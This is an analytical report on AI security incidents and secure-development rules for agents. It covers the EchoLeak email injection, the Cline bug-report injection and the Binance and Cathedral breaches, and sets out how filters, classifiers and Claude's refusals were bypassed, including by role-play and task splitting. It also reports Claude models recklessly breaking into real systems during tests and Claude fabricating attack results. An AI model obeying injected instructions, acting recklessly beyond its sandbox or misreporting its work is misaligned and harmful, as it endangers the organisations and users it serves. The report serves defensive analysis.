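Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a company's emails, files and chats. Aim Labs, the research group of Aim Security, told Microsoft early in 2025 that a stranger could steal private data from Copilot by sending one email. Aim Labs called the flaw EchoLeak and published it in June, after Microsoft had fixed it on its own servers. Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers.

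When an employee asked a question, Copilot searched for relevant material and gave it to the model. If the search returned the stranger's email, the model read it alongside the company's private files. As in the attack on the email assistant, the email instructed the model to put private information in a web address, this time one included in its answer. The employee's browser then contacted that address automatically, as if to load a picture.

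Microsoft had protections against this, but the attack got past each of them. A classifier for detecting injections missed the email because the message seemed to address a human reader. The filter that removed outside links didn't recognise every way of writing one. The browser loaded pictures only from approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft service that would pass the request on to an outside server.

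EchoLeak partly supports every view of the main fault. The model followed a stranger's instructions, and the link filter had an ordinary bug. But a rule that blocked all automatic outside requests once Copilot had read outside mail would have stopped this leak, however the attacker had worded the email or written the link. The case is therefore good evidence for restricting the system, although Microsoft fixed the flaw before any known attack.

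### A bug report that led to an altered release

A breach in February 2026 began with a deceived model. The developers of Cline, a popular open-source coding agent, used another AI agent to sort bug reports, which anyone could file. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that this agent read the title of each report as part of its instructions and had permission to run commands. An attacker could use those commands to tamper with files that Cline's release process also used, and then steal the credentials for publishing new versions.

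Khan published the flaw on 9 February, after getting no reply to his private reports. Cline's developers quickly removed the sorting agent, but made a mistake when cancelling the exposed credentials, and one remained valid. Eight days later somebody used it to publish an altered version of Cline. Khan believes this person found his test attack and copied it.

Users downloaded the altered version about 4,000 times in the eight hours before Cline withdrew it. It installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent, so it seems to have done little damage. But the attacker could have installed something much worse.

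Better training of the model might have stopped the first step. Least privilege would have been more dependable, because an agent that sorts bug reports only needs to read and label them. Cancelling the right credential would also have prevented the altered release, even after the model and the design had failed.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 attackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea rejected the accusation. Binance's own investigation traced the theft back to June, according to a Reuters account in the Korea Times, *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026).

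That month an employee on the team that develops Binance's wallets, which hold and move its cryptocurrency, downloaded a tool that the attackers had tampered with. A person familiar with the case told Reuters that an advertisement had put the malicious version above the real one in search results. Binance later replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the breach had exposed who worked on the wallet team.

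In September a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, interviewed with a company that didn't exist. The engineer met its supposed chief executive by video and downloaded malicious code. On 20 October the attackers used this engineer's computer, together with one of Binance's internal AI tools, to take control of the computers of two wallet developers. Nine days later they used the second developer's computer and the first developer's stolen credentials to run the script that began the theft.

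The attackers moved 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP out of five internet-connected wallets in four minutes, then took bitcoin and other currencies for almost four hours. Binance suspended withdrawals, but that didn't stop the attackers, and it had to devise new procedures to remove the permissions they had given themselves. It froze about $2.85 billion and promised to repay its customers. According to Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews* (2026), co-chief executive Richard Teng said the exchange had replenished 98 per cent of the affected assets.

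*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) lists a fake interview, a tampered developer tool and an internal AI tool among the methods the attackers used. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argues that only the AI tool was new, and that it was new because the victim had AI, "not that the attacker had AI". Attackers have used fake interviews and malicious advertisements for years.

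Segal seems right about what was new, but the new step may not have been decisive. The Korea Times leaves open whether the attackers deceived the tool's model or used the access that came with the engineer's login. If they used the login, the model may have worked perfectly. Either way, a tool available to one engineer helped an intruder take over the computers of colleagues who could move billions of dollars, which suggests that the tool had too much authority. Without the tool, attackers who had already spent four months on the job might have found another way to reach those computers.

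A limit on transfers, enforced by equipment that the wallet developers couldn't change, would have helped however the attackers got in. If Binance had capped transfers from these wallets at $100 million an hour, four hours of theft would have cost at most $400 million, about 6 per cent of the actual loss. Customers would sometimes have waited longer for large withdrawals. David C recommends the same remedy for language models, but here it would apply to the people who write the wallet software.

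### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic

Cathedral, a security company founded in 2026 by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, announced in October that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. In *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, Chowdhary (2026) explains that Cathedral's researchers were working under Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure programme, which allows outsiders to test its systems and report what they find.

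The agents exploited flaws in commercial software that Anthropic and many other companies use for sales and administration. They accessed meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Nobody has named the software or published the flaws.

Anthropic confirms the entry but disputes how much it matters. It says Cathedral reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, including some customers' contact and account details, but not customers' conversations with Claude, the source code or the model weights. It also says Cathedral first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic* points out that the 12 hours would then cover only the successful part of the search. An Anthropic spokesperson quoted in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup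 Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) said the company's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic cut off access the same day.

*前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网, 2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute, relaying the Washington Post's reporting. Cathedral's draft report describes a serious gap between attackers' current abilities and the defences around America's most sensitive technology. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security, breaking some of the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral replies that it kept data access to an absolute minimum.

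Both companies have an interest in their own version of events. Cathedral sells AI security tools and has contracts with three federal agencies, while Anthropic needs customers to trust it with their data. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, read the draft at the Post's invitation. Stamos thought Cathedral had found a significant problem, that nearly every company struggles with outside software connected to its systems, and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

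The facts both sides accept fit the ordinary-software view very well. The agents never had to deceive Claude, and training Claude differently would not have changed the result. Faster fixes from the suppliers would have helped, and so would giving each connected program access to fewer of Anthropic's records. Anthropic disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed their repairs.

### Cybersecurity tests that reached real companies

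Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were working in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package in a public software repository.

The configuration error was an ordinary engineering fault. Testers could have prevented all four incidents by running the models on a network with no physical route to the internet, where one wrong setting couldn't have connected them to it. Exposed credentials and other basic lapses, which Martin found behind most of that summer's test incidents, also made the breaches easier.

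But the models also behaved badly. In its September assessment, Anthropic called their behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they were doing. A more cautious model would have stopped and asked, so people who favour training can also cite these incidents. The incidents are less useful as evidence about deception by attackers, because the only false statement the models received came from their own testers, who believed it.

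### When the AI does what the attacker wants

Anthropic reported the best-known case of misuse in November 2025. A group that the company believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group, apparently seeking intelligence, broke into a small number of them and took private data.

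The group got past Claude's refusals by pretending to work for a security company testing its clients' defences, and by dividing the operation into small tasks that looked innocent on their own. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six decisions in each campaign. Claude also made things up, sometimes claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so the group had to check its results.

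Some outside researchers were unhappy that Anthropic published no technical traces that other defenders could look for, which also made the account hard to check. Anthropic's description is plausible, and more so given the hacking that models have since done in tests. But the estimate of 80 to 90 per cent is the company's own.

Amazon's threat intelligence team reported that between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal or small group used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 FortiGate devices, which companies use as firewalls, in over 55 countries. Amazon saw no sign that the attacker had exploited a flaw in the devices. The attacker looked for devices whose management pages were open to the internet and got in with weak passwords where the owner required no second proof of identity. In some of the networks behind them, the attacker then stole password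 databases and looked for backup systems, which is common preparation for ransomware.

Amazon judged that the attacker had limited skill and used AI to work at a scale that would once have required a larger and more capable team. When a network was well defended, the attacker usually moved on to an easier one. A second login factor would probably have protected most of the victims.

That was at the start of the year, with the models then available. 凤凰网 reports that in September hackers used Claude to help them break into OpenAI, and warned that the AI industry wasn't ready for the risks of its own technology. Basic precautions will still stop attackers who settle for easy targets, but AISI's Zero Energy results suggest that these precautions will be less reliable against an attacker with a newer model and a specific target.

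When an attacker misuses an AI model, the victim can't retrain it and has to rely on ordinary security. The developer can train the model to refuse, run classifiers and watch for accounts whose small requests add up to an attack. Watching is harder when business customers don't want the developer to keep their data. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempt at a system that monitors automatically for misuse while retaining no customer data.

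### The cases by kind of fault

| Main fault | Case | Outcome | What would probably have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model obeyed a stranger and had too much access | EchoLeak, 2025 | Flaw fixed before any known attack | No automatic outside requests after reading outside mail |
| Model obeyed a stranger and had too much access | Cline, February 2026 | Breach; about 4,000 downloads of an altered program | An agent that can only read and label reports |
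| Deceived employees; an AI tool and developers with too much access | Binance, October 2026 | Breach; about $6.3 billion stolen | Transfer limits that developers can't change |
| Flaws in suppliers' software | Cathedral and Anthropic, October 2026 | Researchers reached internal records | Less access for connected software |
| Misconfigured network; reckless models | Claude tests, disclosed July to September 2026 | Accidental entry into real systems in four incidents | A network with no route to the internet |
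| Misuse; refusals that failed | Campaign against about 30 organisations, 2025 | Breach of a small number | Earlier detection by the developer; better security at the targets |
| Misuse; exposed pages and weak passwords | FortiGate devices, early 2026 | Breach of more than 600 devices | A second login factor |

Only the Cline breach clearly began with an outsider deceiving a model. Most of the others began with an employee, a password or a flaw in conventional software, which largely fits the ordinary-software view. But excessive access made the harm possible or much worse in at least three cases, and in the Binance theft it mattered more than how the attackers first got in.

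Ranking the faults by money lost would be a mistake, because one case would decide the result. OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports over $600 million in cryptocurrency thefts in the first months of the year. The Binance theft was about ten times as large. Nearly all the damage would therefore be attributed to either stolen credentials or the AI tool, depending on how that one theft was classified.

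### How often criminals use prompt injection

Nobody has a reliable count of these breaches. Most of the available figures come from companies that sell defences and so have a commercial reason to find the problem serious.

CrowdStrike, a security company, said in its 2026 threat report that attackers had put malicious prompts into legitimate AI tools at more than 90 organisations to steal credentials and cryptocurrency. That description fits attacks in which the prompt arrives in a stranger's email, but it also fits attacks in which malicious software already on a machine prompts the AI tool. In August 2025, for example, attackers added malicious code to Nx, a widely used set of programming tools. On machines that had an AI coding agent installed, the code prompted the agent to search for passwords and keys, though it could have searched for them without the agent.

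Palo Alto Networks, which sells defences, has found web pages with hidden instructions for AI systems, including one that tried to get a fraudulent advertisement past an automated reviewer. Google, which sells AI models and security products, searched a large archive of public web pages for injections. Many were pranks, attempts to improve a site's ranking or requests that AI systems stay away. The number of malicious ones rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, but most were unsophisticated. The search didn't cover private email, where an assistant with access to an account number would be most exposed.

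By August 2026, criminals had begun to develop tools for indirect injection, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026). This is a reason to expect more attacks, but it doesn't show how many have succeeded.

The evidence fits the view that criminals know about prompt injection and experiment with it, but still make most of their money in older ways. They may not need it yet, because a criminal who can get into hundreds of networks through weak passwords has little reason to spend weeks wording an email to trick an AI system.

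### What a list of incidents leaves out

Companies usually disclose a breach only when they have noticed it and have a reason to make it public. The use of a stolen password often leaves a strange login in the records, but an agent that forwards a file by following instructions in an email may leave a record that looks like normal work.

The totals could be badly distorted if investigators identify some causes more often than others. Nobody knows the real rates, but suppose investigators identify the cause of 60 per cent of breaches through stolen passwords and only 10 per cent of those through deceived agents. If public reports list 90 breaches through stolen passwords and 10 through deceived agents, the true numbers are 90 / 0.6 = 150 and 10 / 0.1 = 100. Deceived agents would then account for 40 per cent of these breaches but only 10 per cent of the reported ones.

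Publicity can also have the opposite effect, because the use of an AI tool makes a theft more newsworthy, while thousands of firms lose money through stolen passwords without press coverage. Software wrote the OECD entry from a news article, so its statement that AI enabled the thefts is reliable only if the article was accurate and the software summarized it correctly.

Even a complete list of breaches wouldn't show how likely a breach is, because it would leave out how many systems were exposed. Ten breaches would be far more alarming among a hundred agents that can pay bills than among ten million. Most companies have only recently given agents access to anything worth stealing, so a low count of past injections is weak evidence that an assistant with access to its owner's bank details next year will be safe.

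## What secure development requires and what it costs

The firm that sells the email assistant has to decide how to build its next version without waiting for better breach statistics. It can draw on guidance published since November 2023, when Britain's NCSC and America's CISA released *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* with the support of agencies in 18 countries. The British government followed with a voluntary code of practice in January 2025. That April, ETSI, a European standards body, published a technical specification, TS 104 223, based on the code. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*, the specification has 13 principles, divided into 72 items that a firm can track.

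In December 2025 ETSI turned the specification into a full European standard, EN 304 223. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces it to both the 2023 guidelines and the British code. The standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), divides most duties among developers, who create or adapt a model or system; operators, who put it to use; and data custodians, who control its data. The firm with the email assistant is both a developer and an operator. In the standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation.

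The table shows how the firm could rebuild the assistant in stages. For each stage, the last column gives what the people who would put it first see as the main fault.

| Stage | Fault it prevents | Evidence a reviewer should demand | View that would put it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the task needs a model | A fallible model doing a simple program's job | A comparison with a version that has no model | Some uses should wait |
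| Write the threat model | Defences against the wrong attacker | Outcomes that must never happen, each with the control that blocks it | Some uses should wait |
| Record where data and components come from | Poisoned data, altered files, forgotten libraries | An inventory that matches the running system | Ordinary software security |
| Separate untrusted content from authority | A confused deputy | For each tool, the code that blocks a forbidden call | Systems must limit the damage |
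| Test with adaptive attackers | Defences that stop only familiar attacks | Results for each scenario, by number of attempts | Models can learn to resist |
| Release with limited permissions | One missed flaw that harms every customer | The settings on a new account | Systems must limit the damage |
| Log and monitor | An attack that looks like normal work | An explanation of a staged attack from the logs alone | Ordinary software security |
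| Respond to incidents | A known breach that continues | The dated record of a drill | Ordinary software security |
| Patch and retire | Old flaws and forgotten access | Proof that retired credentials no longer work | Ordinary software security |

### Deciding what the model is for

The owner wants the assistant to sort mail, summarise it, check invoices and occasionally give someone a bank account number for a refund. Giving out the number doesn't require a model, because the firm can put a button in the reply window that inserts it after the owner has chosen the recipient. The model then doesn't need access to the private file, and an email can't be used to trick it into revealing a number it can't read. But the firm must also hide the number in the owner's sent mail, where the model could otherwise find it.

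ETSI requires firms deciding whether to create an AI system to document the problem they want to solve and the security risks. Developers must also manage the risk from abilities the product doesn't use, such as accepting images when the task involves only text. The vLLM flaw shows the benefit, since it did not affect servers running text-only models.

The assistant's threat model could fit on a page. The main attacker can send any number of emails, has a subscription to practise on and knows how the product works. FDD's *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a submission to NIST from a Washington think tank, recommends starting with unacceptable outcomes and working backwards, a method it takes from the Idaho National Laboratory. The firm might list a stranger getting the account number and the owner permanently losing their mail. It would then trace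 and block every path to each outcome.

FDD also asserts that most agent failures are "authority failures", in which someone let the agent do something it should never have been able to do. It gives no count, and the breaches of 2025 and 2026 only partly support the claim. But its method doesn't depend on the claim, because a firm can list a few disasters much more easily than it can list every way of wording an email.

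The standard requires the firm to revisit its threat model whenever it adds or changes a setting. "Act without asking" in Claude for Chrome is the sort of setting that deserves this review. The standard's examples of attacks to consider are data poisoning and two ways of extracting facts about the training data. Indirect prompt injection appears only in the introduction, so a firm that considered only these examples could miss the attack most likely to hurt its customers.

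### Suppliers and permissions

Developers who supply a model must publish cryptographic hashes of its components. A hash is a short number computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. ETSI also recommends that developers record the web address of each page of public training data and when they downloaded it, because they will probably discover poisoning only after training, if at all. If a developer learns that an attacker bought an expired domain in March, it can use dated records to find the pages it downloaded from that domain afterwards. Without those records, it may have to distrust the whole dataset.

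Add-ons for agents need the same care. FDD cites the security company Koi, which examined about 10,700 add-ons, called "skills", on the ClawHub marketplace and found that 824 were malicious. A firm that installed ten at random would have a 55 per cent chance of getting at least one malicious skill (1 − 0.923¹⁰). Firms don't choose entirely at random, but a malicious skill can also have a useful description. FDD wants federal agencies to require every supplier to provide an AI version of the software bill of materials.

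ETSI requires that an AI system get only the permissions it needs to function, after a risk assessment. A firm can apply this principle, called least privilege, to each permission separately and still build a dangerous system. The original assistant had a legitimate reason for each of its permissions, but the leak came from combining them. A reviewer should therefore check which combinations of tools could send private data to an outsider. An assistant with 12 tools has 66 pairs, which a reviewer can check in an afternoon, although some leaks need a chain of more than two tools.

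The firm might then use a design like CaMeL for tasks that send something, accept the extra computation those tasks would require, and let a model with no tools write the summaries.

The assistant should also log in as itself. If it uses the owner's password, the mail server can't tell its actions from the owner's, and the owner can stop it only by changing the password. A separate credential can allow reading but not deleting, expire after an hour, and be revoked without affecting anything else. NIST has begun a series on this subject. In *Back to the Future*, Fisher (2026) argued in August that agents need a strong identity foundation. In *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, Booth (2026) set out principles for designers in October.

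### Testing and release

The standard requires a security assessment before release but only recommends independent testers. It doesn't specify how many attacks to attempt or mention adaptive attackers, so a firm could probably satisfy it by replaying a thousand old malicious emails.

A better test would give people and attack programs the full design and 200 attempts at each scenario. They should also attack a copy of the assistant with its defences switched off. If they can't hijack that copy, their failure against the protected one is weak evidence that the defences work. Anthropic found this when its perfect scores for computer use did not hold up against a stronger attacker. Thirty scenarios would take 6,000 attempts on the protected version. At ten cents each, the computing would cost $600, far less than paying staff to write the scenarios and study the failures.

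The firm will have to pay this cost more than once. ETSI recommends that developers treat a major update as a new model and test it again. Since Mythos 5.1 and the GPT-6.2 models each lost some resistance to jailbreaks, the firm would be wise to repeat its own tests even after an update its supplier calls minor.

On 1 May 2026 CISA (2026) and five partner agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain published *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*. According to TechInformed, the guidance covers risks related to privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability. The agencies advise organisations to build in controls from the start and use agents on lower-risk tasks first, according to the law firm A&O Shearman.

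For the assistant, that could mean a first release that reads and drafts messages but leaves all sending to the owner. A later release might reply by itself to people the owner has already written to. The firm should write down the condition for this step before launch, because afterwards its customers and sales staff will both want to take it early. Three months without an incident is a poor condition, because attackers may not have noticed a product with a hundred customers.

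### After release

ETSI requires operators to log what the system and its users do, but only recommends analysing the logs. An agent's logs should also show what the model had read before each tool call, so that an investigator can tell whose instructions it followed. Such logs contain pieces of private mail, so the firm should store message identifiers instead of full text where it can, and restrict who can look them up.

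Operators and developers must also publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities and test their plans for incidents and recovery. The Cline breach is a good argument for both, because reports went unanswered and one credential was not cancelled. A drill in which staff cancel every credential and then try the old ones would probably have found the one that still worked. The assistant's makers should also practise turning off its ability to send for all customers within minutes, while keeping its ability to read.

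Retiring a product securely is easy to neglect because the product no longer earns anything. ETSI requires the data and configuration to be securely deleted. The firm should also cancel the assistant's access to customers' mailboxes and keep paying for the domain name the assistant uses. Old copies may go on contacting that domain for years, and if the firm let it lapse, whoever bought it could answer them.

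### What the law requires in December 2026

Much of this guidance binds nobody.

| Document | Who must follow it | How compliance is checked | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| International guidelines, 2023 | Nobody | No formal check | Voluntary |
| UK code, 2025 | Nobody | No formal check | Voluntary |
| TS 104 223 and EN 304 223 | Firms whose contracts demand it | Assessment using ETSI's guide, TS 104 216 | Current |
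| NIST SP 800-53 security controls | US federal agencies | Assessors, using a companion document | In force; versions for AI agents unfinished |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Assessment before sale, often by the provider | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of connected products sold in the EU | Duty to report now; assessment before sale later | Partly in force |

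National standards bodies had to adopt EN 304 223 by 30 September 2026, but the deadline didn't require companies to follow it. The Estonian standards body, EVS, lists no EU directive or regulation behind the standard in its entry, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). A firm that meets the standard therefore isn't automatically presumed to comply with the AI Act.

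In the United States, NIST is preparing "overlays" that would adapt SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that federal agencies already follow, for AI systems. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a complete set of controls tailored to a particular use. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes five overlays, two of them for agents. So far, NIST has published an annotated outline of one, for models that make predictions. NIST renamed the project in October, after an executive order required agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

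In March, FDD urged NIST to hurry the agent overlays because federal agencies were already deploying agents. It pointed out that SP 800-53 assumes each logged action can be traced to a particular actor, which is hard when agents create other agents. NIST's existing advice on secure development of generative AI also covers only the model, not the deployment of agents. A new edition of the attack catalogue by Vassilev and colleagues should help with part of this because, according to NIST (2026), it concentrates on agents. NIST is accepting comments on the draft until 18 December.

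Europe has gone further, though more slowly than it planned. *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. The systems must resist attempts by outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must include measures against data poisoning, tampered pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. Article 15 doesn't name prompt injection, but the general duty to resist outsiders seems to cover it.

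The article does not specify what attack success rate is appropriate, but calls for the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues find shortcomings in these provisions and a gap between the law's terms and those of machine-learning research. A regulator would have trouble choosing a maximum rate, because a model's measured rate depends heavily on the attacker.

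In July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, which include screening job applicants and judging creditworthiness. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. This gives companies some reason to launch early and leave an old design alone, even if a redesign would be safer.

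Steptoe, a law firm, notes that the delay doesn't affect the Act's bans on certain practices or its rules for general-purpose models. The most capable of those models must already have adequate cybersecurity. The email assistant isn't a high-risk system, so Article 15 will apply to it only if the firm sells it for something like sorting job applications. In that case, Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Small and medium-sized companies face the lower figure, which is €300,000 for a firm with a turnover of €10 million.

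The Cyber Resilience Act matters more to the firm. It covers software and hardware that connects to another device or a network, as McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act* explains, and most of it applies from 11 December 2027. It covers an assistant that customers install, along with the servers that assistant depends on, but generally not one they use only through a browser. Makers will have to design products securely and handle vulnerabilities throughout each product's support period, normally at least five years. An AI product that meets these requirements can also count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15.

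The law already requires part of secure development. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report severe incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. itcko's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) gives the deadlines. If the firm learns on Monday morning that strangers' emails are extracting account numbers, it must send an early warning by Tuesday morning and a fuller notification by Thursday morning. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. Including workarounds suits prompt injection, since the firm can withdraw a tool in a day even if nobody can ever fix the model completely.

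Firms file reports through a single website run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, as described in ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*. The European Commission allows the national team that receives a report to delay sharing it with other countries in exceptional cases, presumably because attackers would want to steal a list of unrepaired flaws. Before reporting was required, companies' disclosure of vulnerabilities was mainly voluntary, according to *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026). In time, the reports should give regulators a better count of deceived agents than anyone has now, though the public may not see it.

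### Who pays and who bears the loss

Suppose that separating the assistant's reading from its sending costs the firm $200,000 a year and saves 90 customers from thefts averaging $5,000. Customers gain $450,000, so the work is clearly worth doing. But if the firm refunds only a fifth of such losses, it saves just $90,000 and is better off leaving the assistant as it is. A firm that bears a share *s* of its customers' losses will pay for protection only if

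*s* × (losses prevented) > cost of protection,

which here requires *s* to be above 44 per cent.

In 2001 the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson compared who bore the burden of proof in different countries when a customer disputed a cash-machine withdrawal. American banks generally had to refund the customer unless they could show that the claim was false, while British banks could more easily blame the customer. Anderson reported that British banks spent more on security yet suffered more fraud, because their staff had less reason to be careful.

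ETSI's standard does little to change this calculation. It lets operators choose controls by weighing their cost against the operator's own "corporate risk tolerance", which needn't include what customers could lose. Developers must warn operators about threats they can't remove, and operators must warn users. For prompt injection, the warning ends up with the user, who is least able to act on it because they can't redesign the assistant and probably can't compare its security with a rival's before buying.

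From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a new Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI, as a product. Makers will be liable for defects, including security defects, that injure people, damage property or destroy personal data. The directive doesn't cover purely financial loss, so a customer who loses money after an AI assistant leaks an account number would have to rely on the contract, data protection law or other national rules. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI but withdrew it in 2025.

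Lai and Spring worry about a different incentive, the pressure that growing demand for AI puts on developers to take shortcuts and repair them later. The two call AI the "high interest credit card" of this kind of debt. For example, removing the email assistant's access to the private file takes almost no work before launch, but it could be harder a year later, when customers may have built their routines around that access.

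### What companies report doing

Practice seems to be improving from a low base. In the World Economic Forum's 2025 survey of business and security leaders, 37 per cent said their organisation had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before using them. In the 2026 edition, 64 per cent said so. Such a process might be anything from a serious adaptive test to a questionnaire that the supplier fills in, so the improvement in actual security could be much smaller.

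IBM's 2025 study covered 600 organisations that had suffered data breaches. Thirteen per cent reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97 per cent of those lacked proper access controls for AI. The often-quoted 97 per cent figure rests on about 78 organisations. It would be more informative alongside the share of unbreached organisations that also lacked the controls, since victims may lack them simply because most organisations do. IBM also has a commercial interest, because it sells security services. Still, neither survey seems to show that most companies already follow the stages above.

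### Asking permission too often

When firms don't want to restrict an agent, they often have it ask a person for approval before acting. The six agencies' guidance treats human approval of high-impact actions as a core requirement, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. Approval works only if the person can tell a bad request from a good one and is still paying attention when a bad one comes.

Research on browser warnings is mildly encouraging because it shows that people heed some of them. In 2013 Akhawe and Felt studied more than 25 million warnings that people saw in ordinary use. Users clicked past 70 per cent of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only 33 per cent of Firefox's, so the design of a warning may matter a great deal. They clicked past fewer than a quarter of warnings about malicious software or phishing.

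A harder problem is that people often miss things that rarely appear. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search cluttered pictures for a tool, much as airport staff search bags. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when one picture in a hundred did. An attacker's request to the owner of an email assistant would be far rarer. If the assistant sends its owner 40 requests a day and one malicious request arrives every 250 days, the owner has to spot one in 10,000.

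Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93 per cent of its requests for permission. Most of those requests were presumably harmless, so this doesn't prove that people had stopped reading them. The company also found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent, though experienced users also interrupted it more often. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. This is reasonable when the agent edits code they can restore, but much less so when it sends an email they can't recall.

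The best remedy is to ask for approval less often. When Anthropic's own staff used a version of Claude Code that could reach only certain files and servers, the number of approval requests fell by 84 per cent. The email assistant could ask only before writing to someone new, perhaps twice a day, which would make the malicious request one in 500. The owner could still miss a request that rare, so code should block the worst outcomes even if the owner approves them.

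Ordinary code should build the approval screen the owner sees from the actual recipient and the exact message. If the model describes its own request, an attacker who controls the model also controls the description.

ETSI requires any firm that relies on human oversight to design and verify technical measures that make the oversight reduce risk. The firm can test whether the oversight works by occasionally sending owners a fake malicious request, which does nothing if approved, and counting how many refuse it. If half of them approve it, the firm shouldn't claim that a person reviews every dangerous action.

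### The case against heavy requirements

Security work delays useful products and burdens small firms most. If each of the 72 items in ETSI's specification took 20 hours to carry out and document, the total would be 1,440 hours, which is about 15 per cent of a year's work for a company of five people but a negligible share for a company of five thousand. Delaying an assistant that saves 10,000 people two hours a month by six months would lose them 120,000 hours. Rules that only large companies can afford to follow might also leave customers with fewer suppliers, so a flaw in one supplier's product would affect more people.

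The EU has conceded part of this in its July regulation, which says that late technical standards and late national arrangements made compliance a heavier burden than expected. A company can't sensibly prepare for an assessment without written criteria.

Paperwork can also displace the work it is supposed to record, because writing documents that nobody uses takes time away from the code between the model and its tools. The assistant's makers could write a threat model, train their staff, keep logs and commission a test with old attacks, and still ship a product that sends the account number to a stranger.

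FDD replies that its recommendations are meant to make adoption sustainable, not to slow it. It argues that agents leave less time to correct mistakes than earlier technology did, because attackers can exploit in months a gap that might once have gone unused for years. This argument is persuasive for agents with real authority, but much less so for those with little, such as a program that sorts newsletters.

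Requirements could therefore depend on what the product can do if an attacker controls its model. A version of the assistant that only reads and drafts mail could go on sale after a short review, because the owner still sends every message. The firm would have to complete the full set of tests and records only if it wanted the assistant to send mail or move money by itself. This would also give the firm a commercial reason to leave out permissions its customers don't need.

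## What changes when the system is military

The firm that sells the email assistant may never face a skilled attacker, but a military buyer should expect one from the first day, because deceiving the other side is an ordinary part of war and the enemy employs people to do it.

The enemy can also capture equipment and take it apart. Suppose an army flies 1,000 drones that recognise vehicles, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of coming down intact on the enemy's side. The enemy will almost certainly recover at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.996 per cent). Designers can encrypt the model's weights in storage, but the drone has to decrypt them to use them, so a good laboratory may still extract them. The enemy would then have white-box access to every other drone running the same model.

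Realistic training data is scarce for military systems. A civilian developer who needs pictures of cars can photograph any street, but few pictures exist of an enemy's newest vehicle under nets, in snow, from the height of a particular drone. The enemy can also repaint the vehicle so that it no longer matches them.

People may have to decide very fast. If a guard post detects an attacking drone one kilometre away and the drone flies at 50 metres a second, the crew has 20 seconds. They can approve a shot in that time but can't investigate much.

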